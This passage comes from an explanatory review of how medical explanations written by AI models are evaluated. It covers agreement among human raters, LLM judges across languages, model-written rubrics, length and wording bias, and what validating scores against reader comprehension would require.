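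That is a fair defence of the reviewers, but the low ICC is still a concern, because people can agree that ten texts are good without agreeing on which is best. In the safety ratings, for example, reviewers agreed that unsafe outputs were rare but not on which ones were unsafe. They called an output safe in 131 of 150 judgements, and any two of them agreed 78.1% of the time, which gives a Gwet's coefficient of 0.72. Raters who flagged outputs as unsafe at random at the same rate would agree 77.9% of the time, so Fleiss' kappa for the same judgements is about 0.01. Nine of the ten outputs were flagged by at least one of the 15 reviewers, but none by more than five.

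### Language models as judges

An *LLM judge*, a language model that scores another model's output, costs far less than a panel of physicians, but whether it gives the same scores can depend on the language. *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on medical questions in nine languages. For three of the languages, experts and an LLM judge scored the same 45 answers for completeness, safety and three other qualities.

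| Language | Experts' average (1–5) | Judge's average | Scores within one point | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 3.84 | 3.85 | 95.6% | 0.77 |
| Chinese | 4.36 | 3.92 | 88.9% | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 4.68 | 3.93 | 64.4% | 0.11 |

A concordance of 1 requires identical scores, so the figure falls if the judge ranks answers differently from the experts or scores them more harshly. In Japanese, the judge was harsher by three-quarters of a point. The Japanese experts also gave nearly everything high marks, which lowers this coefficient much as it lowers the ICC. The Japanese concordance of 0.11 therefore doesn't prove that the judge reads Japanese badly. Each language had its own experts, and the Japanese ones may have been lenient. But a developer who had checked the judge only in Thai would have had no reason to expect such a gap in Japanese.

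English results are mixed too. In the study by Bologna and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as the physicians agreed with one another, and sometimes better. The researchers recommend using it to supplement experts where they are scarce, not to replace them. In the intensive-care study, GPT-4o and the specialists' majority both favoured the new analysis for reasoning and actionability, but their average kappa on individual pairs was between −0.03 and 0.08. The specialists also disagreed with one another, which limits how well any judge could match them.

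### Rubrics that a model writes

A judge needs criteria, and having physicians write them is expensive. In *Automated Rubrics for Reliable Evaluation of Medical Dialogue Systems*, Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026) had cooperating language-model agents write a separate rubric for each medical conversation. The agents search trusted medical sources, break what they find into single facts, work out what the user needs, and turn both into criteria worth between −10 and 10 points, and then a final agent looks for gaps.

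The researchers checked the results against physicians' criteria for 254 conversations from HealthBench. The automatic rubrics covered about half of the physicians' criteria (50.2%), compared with 40.8% when GPT-4o wrote a rubric in one step and 4.2% for a general checklist. In a separate run, leaving out the agent that considers the user's needs cut coverage from 41% to 27%, a much larger drop than leaving out any other agent caused. Much of what physicians look for evidently depends on who is asking, and that part is also the most relevant to understanding.

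The rubrics did help a judge notice errors. The team took good answers and changed one important clinical fact in each. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the judge's score for ranking the sound answer above the flawed one rose from 0.794 without a rubric to 0.977 with an automatic one. But even with the rubric, the judge called 62% of pairs a tie and preferred the sound answer in the other 38%. Without it, the judge preferred the sound answer in 18.5% of pairs and sometimes chose the flawed one, which never happened with the rubric.

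### Length and polish

Raters may reward an explanation for being long or well written. In Bologna and colleagues' study, doctors' answers were the shortest, averaging 106 tokens (short pieces of text), against 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. When physicians rated whole answers for correctness from 0 to 1, the doctors' answers got 0.78 and the models' got 0.92 and 0.93. When they rated single sentences, the doctors' answers got 0.99. The researchers suspect that raters mistook length and style for accuracy. Raters of whole answers may also have marked down omissions, which would be reasonable, though not strictly a matter of correctness.

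LLM judges seem to respond to wording as well. In the intensive-care study, the software under study and its predictions stayed the same throughout, but GPT-4o's preference changed with the wording. The new analysis came with labels written by a language model, such as "Progressive AKI" for a failing kidney. With the labels, GPT-4o preferred the resulting texts to those from the older analysis by 33 to 15. Without them, the result was 24 to 23. When Yeo and colleagues had a language model summarise the older analysis first, the older analysis won by 39 to 11. The labels did contain some real information from other patients' records, so the comparisons didn't test wording alone.

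Long checklists may favour long answers simply because a fuller answer has more chances to meet a criterion. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 30 yes-or-no criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases. Physicians' answers to a sample of the cases met 34% of the criteria, while 11 leading models met between 40% and 52%. The comparison is loose, because other physicians graded the physicians and GPT-5.1 graded the models. If it holds, we can't tell from the score alone whether the models give better advice than physicians or are rewarded for saying more, including points that are unlikely to help a patient.

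None of these studies isolates the effect of length on scores. An experiment could do so by adding true but unnecessary sentences to an explanation and testing whether its score rose while readers' comprehension stayed the same or fell.

### The case for keeping the scores

A good argument for rubric scores is that the alternatives are too slow for most of the work. The Split trial took five months to recruit patients for four short texts, and by the time the results appeared, the model used for two of the texts was more than two years old. Developers have to compare thousands of replies before each release. One physician's rating of a whole answer costs about $1.70 at the $25 an hour that Bologna and colleagues paid. An automatic rubric takes about 43 seconds to produce, and a judge can then apply the same criteria to any number of replies.

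Many failures are also obvious without a comprehension trial. In *HealMed*, the judge scored 10% of English answers below 3 out of 5, compared with 47% in Swahili and 60% in Zulu. Nearly a third of the Zulu answers were partly or wholly in the wrong language. No experts checked the judge's Zulu scores, but a reader who doesn't know English can't understand an explanation written in English.

This supports using scores to throw out bad explanations. It gives much less support for ranking the rest, because their scores cluster near the top, raters disagree about individual texts, and a change of wording can reverse the result. If a new model's explanations average 4.6 for clarity and the old one's average 4.5, patients may not notice any difference.

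### What a validated score would need

To show that a score measures understanding, researchers would have to check that it predicts how well readers do on a test. They could collect perhaps a hundred explanations, from poor to excellent, and have raters or a judge score them. Other people would each read one version of an explanation and answer questions hard enough that many get some wrong. If the score measures understanding, readers of the higher-scoring explanations should get more answers right, and the score should predict this better than a word count or a readability formula does. The result should also hold for new topics and for readers who left school early.

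Disagreement among raters limits how well any such score can do. In the standard theory of testing, the highest correlation that two imperfect measures can be expected to show is

r(max) = √(reliability of the score × reliability of the test)

If a test is fairly reliable (0.8) and a score has a reliability of only 0.08, as in the example above, the correlation between them can be at most about 0.25. Raising the score's reliability to 0.67 raises that limit to about 0.73. Evaluators can do this by averaging scores from more raters or by including explanations that really differ in quality.

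Predicting comprehension would still not be enough for advice, because readers can understand advice that is wrong. To show that explanations help people, a score would also have to predict their choices when some of the advice is right and some is wrong. Explanations with higher scores should lead more people to follow the right advice without leading more people to follow the wrong advice. The written explanations in the mole experiment would have failed this test on the wrong advice, although a rater who saw only the text might have given them excellent marks.
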